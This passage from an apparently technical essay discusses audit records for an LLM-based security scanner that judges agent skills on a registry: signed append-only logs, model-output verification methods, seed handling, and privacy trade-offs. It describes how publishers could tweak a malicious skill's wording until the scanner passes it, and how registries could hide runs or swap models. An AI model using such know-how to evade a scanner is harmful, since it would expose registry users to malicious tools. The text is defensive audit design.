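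The record of files opened matters when the judge works as an agent. ClawScan already collects some of this information. Its judge must return a receipt containing the path and hash of a required file and a random challenge value, as evidence that it opened the file on that run. Newer receipts also list the other files it inspected. OpenClaw does not publish these details, but they would help an auditor work out whether two runs disagreed because the judge had looked at different files.

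Raw output needs to include failed runs. If a registry repeats every scan that times out without recording the timeout, and long malicious skills time out more often, the successful runs are misleading. OpenClaw's current audit statuses include "Pending" and "Error", which at least prevents an unfinished scan from looking like a pass.

In the example, the earlier attempt shows that the skill went from no passes in three runs to one after the publisher changed a sentence. That could easily be chance. If the next version got two passes, the reviewer would have more reason to suspect that someone was adjusting the text to get past the scanner.

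Collecting these details is feasible. For a manual diagnostic of ClawScan, OpenClaw checks the source revision, the versions of several programs and the hash of every input file before it calls a model. But it then deletes the raw reports and uploads only a summary, a list of events and the version checks. That may be sensible for a test that publishes nothing, but the raw reports would be the most valuable part of an audit record for a listing decision.

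### Signatures and append-only logs

A registry can digitally sign each record with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the registry issued it and that nobody else has altered it. The registry itself could still quietly edit its records after an incident. Docs.rs' *hunt scan* describes a software library for scanning agent tools that already includes signed scan receipts and a permanent scan history.

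The registry holds the private key, though, so it could sign a new version of an old record. An append-only log makes such a change detectable. The log combines the hashes of records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, represents the whole log. Changing any old record changes the root, so outsiders who have saved earlier roots can notice it. Proving that one record belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to expose improperly issued website certificates.

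The log can't show that the record was true when the registry wrote it. A registry could invent a scan, name the wrong model or run ten scans and log only the one it preferred. To make selective logging harder, the registry can log each submission and the planned number of runs before scanning starts, and give the publisher a receipt. A missing result would then be visible. Outsiders also have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest registry could show different logs to different people.

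### Checking which model produced an output

A signed record can name a model that the registry never used, or one that its provider replaced with a cheaper copy. An auditor who has the model's weights can test for this by running the recorded text through the model again. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the recorded tokens at once. Rounding causes small differences even when the model is the same, so the test has to distinguish them from differences caused by another model.

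*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. The provider saves a compact code for the largest activations while generating the text. The auditor recomputes the activations and accepts small differences. In the experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. The code takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 2,000-token scan report would need about 16 kilobytes.

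*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a particular model produced a text. One version needs only the output tokens and the seed. Given the same seed and the recorded text so far, a trusted copy of the model should choose the same token at almost every position. Occasional differences between nearly tied tokens are normal, but a pattern of larger differences indicates that something else produced the text. Within 300 tokens, this test almost perfectly distinguished normal output from that of a copy with its weights reduced to four bits. A second version, which compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens to do the same.

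Both methods suit open models. For a proprietary model, only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights could do the check, so a registry that buys scans from that provider mostly has to trust it.

A registry could also try many seeds, keep the run it preferred and still pass the check. Computing the seed from the file's hash would prevent this, but an attacker with the same open model could then compute the seed too and search privately for a version of the file that passes the scan. The registry can avoid both problems by computing the seed from both the file's hash and a secret key. It publishes a hash of the key in advance and shows the key itself only to auditors.

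### Openness, privacy and storage

A detailed record helps attackers as well as honest publishers, and it is hard to help only the publishers. According to *HTTP API*, ClawHub shows the public redacted evidence for a flagged skill but shows the owner the original snippets. An attacker who submits a malicious skill is its owner, so the redaction doesn't hide the snippets from the person best placed to misuse them.

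But honest owners need those snippets, and hiding them achieves little when an attacker can run an open-source scanner privately. Attackers gain more from learning how close a verdict was than from seeing the snippets. If the registry reports that one run in three passed, attackers know that another small edit might be enough.

A reasonable compromise is to tell the owner which lines caused a refusal and why, but keep the scores and the split between runs for reviewers and auditors. The registry can publish the hashes and the final decision immediately, then release more details once the case is closed. Honest publishers lose some information about whether their refusal was borderline, so a registry that withholds these details should offer them a human review.

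OpenClaw already lets researchers who find a malicious skill on ClawHub report the sensitive details privately and publicly propose only a change to the scanner's configuration. Maintainers test accepted changes on a public benchmark and save dated results. OpenClaw also publishes a weekly dataset of ClawHub's security results. Anyone who saves successive copies could look for verdicts that changed while a skill's files stayed the same.

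Permanent logs conflict with privacy because a skill may contain someone's personal information or a password that the publisher included by accident, and nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log. The log should therefore hold only hashes, with the files and raw output in restricted storage where they can be deleted. Including a random value in each hash stops people from guessing short or predictable contents. The log can identify each reviewer by a fixed number, so that an auditor can spot one who approves almost everything while the reviewer's name stays hidden from angry publishers.

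Storing the transcripts would cost a tiny fraction of what the scans cost. At four bytes per token, complete AI-Infra-Guard transcripts for the whole ClawHub collection would take up about 100 gigabytes, or around $2 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. After a year of daily rescans, the transcripts would total about 38 terabytes and cost roughly $750 a month to store. A registry could reduce this by keeping complete transcripts only for listing decisions and changed verdicts. For routine scans that agree with the previous one, it could keep just the result and configuration.
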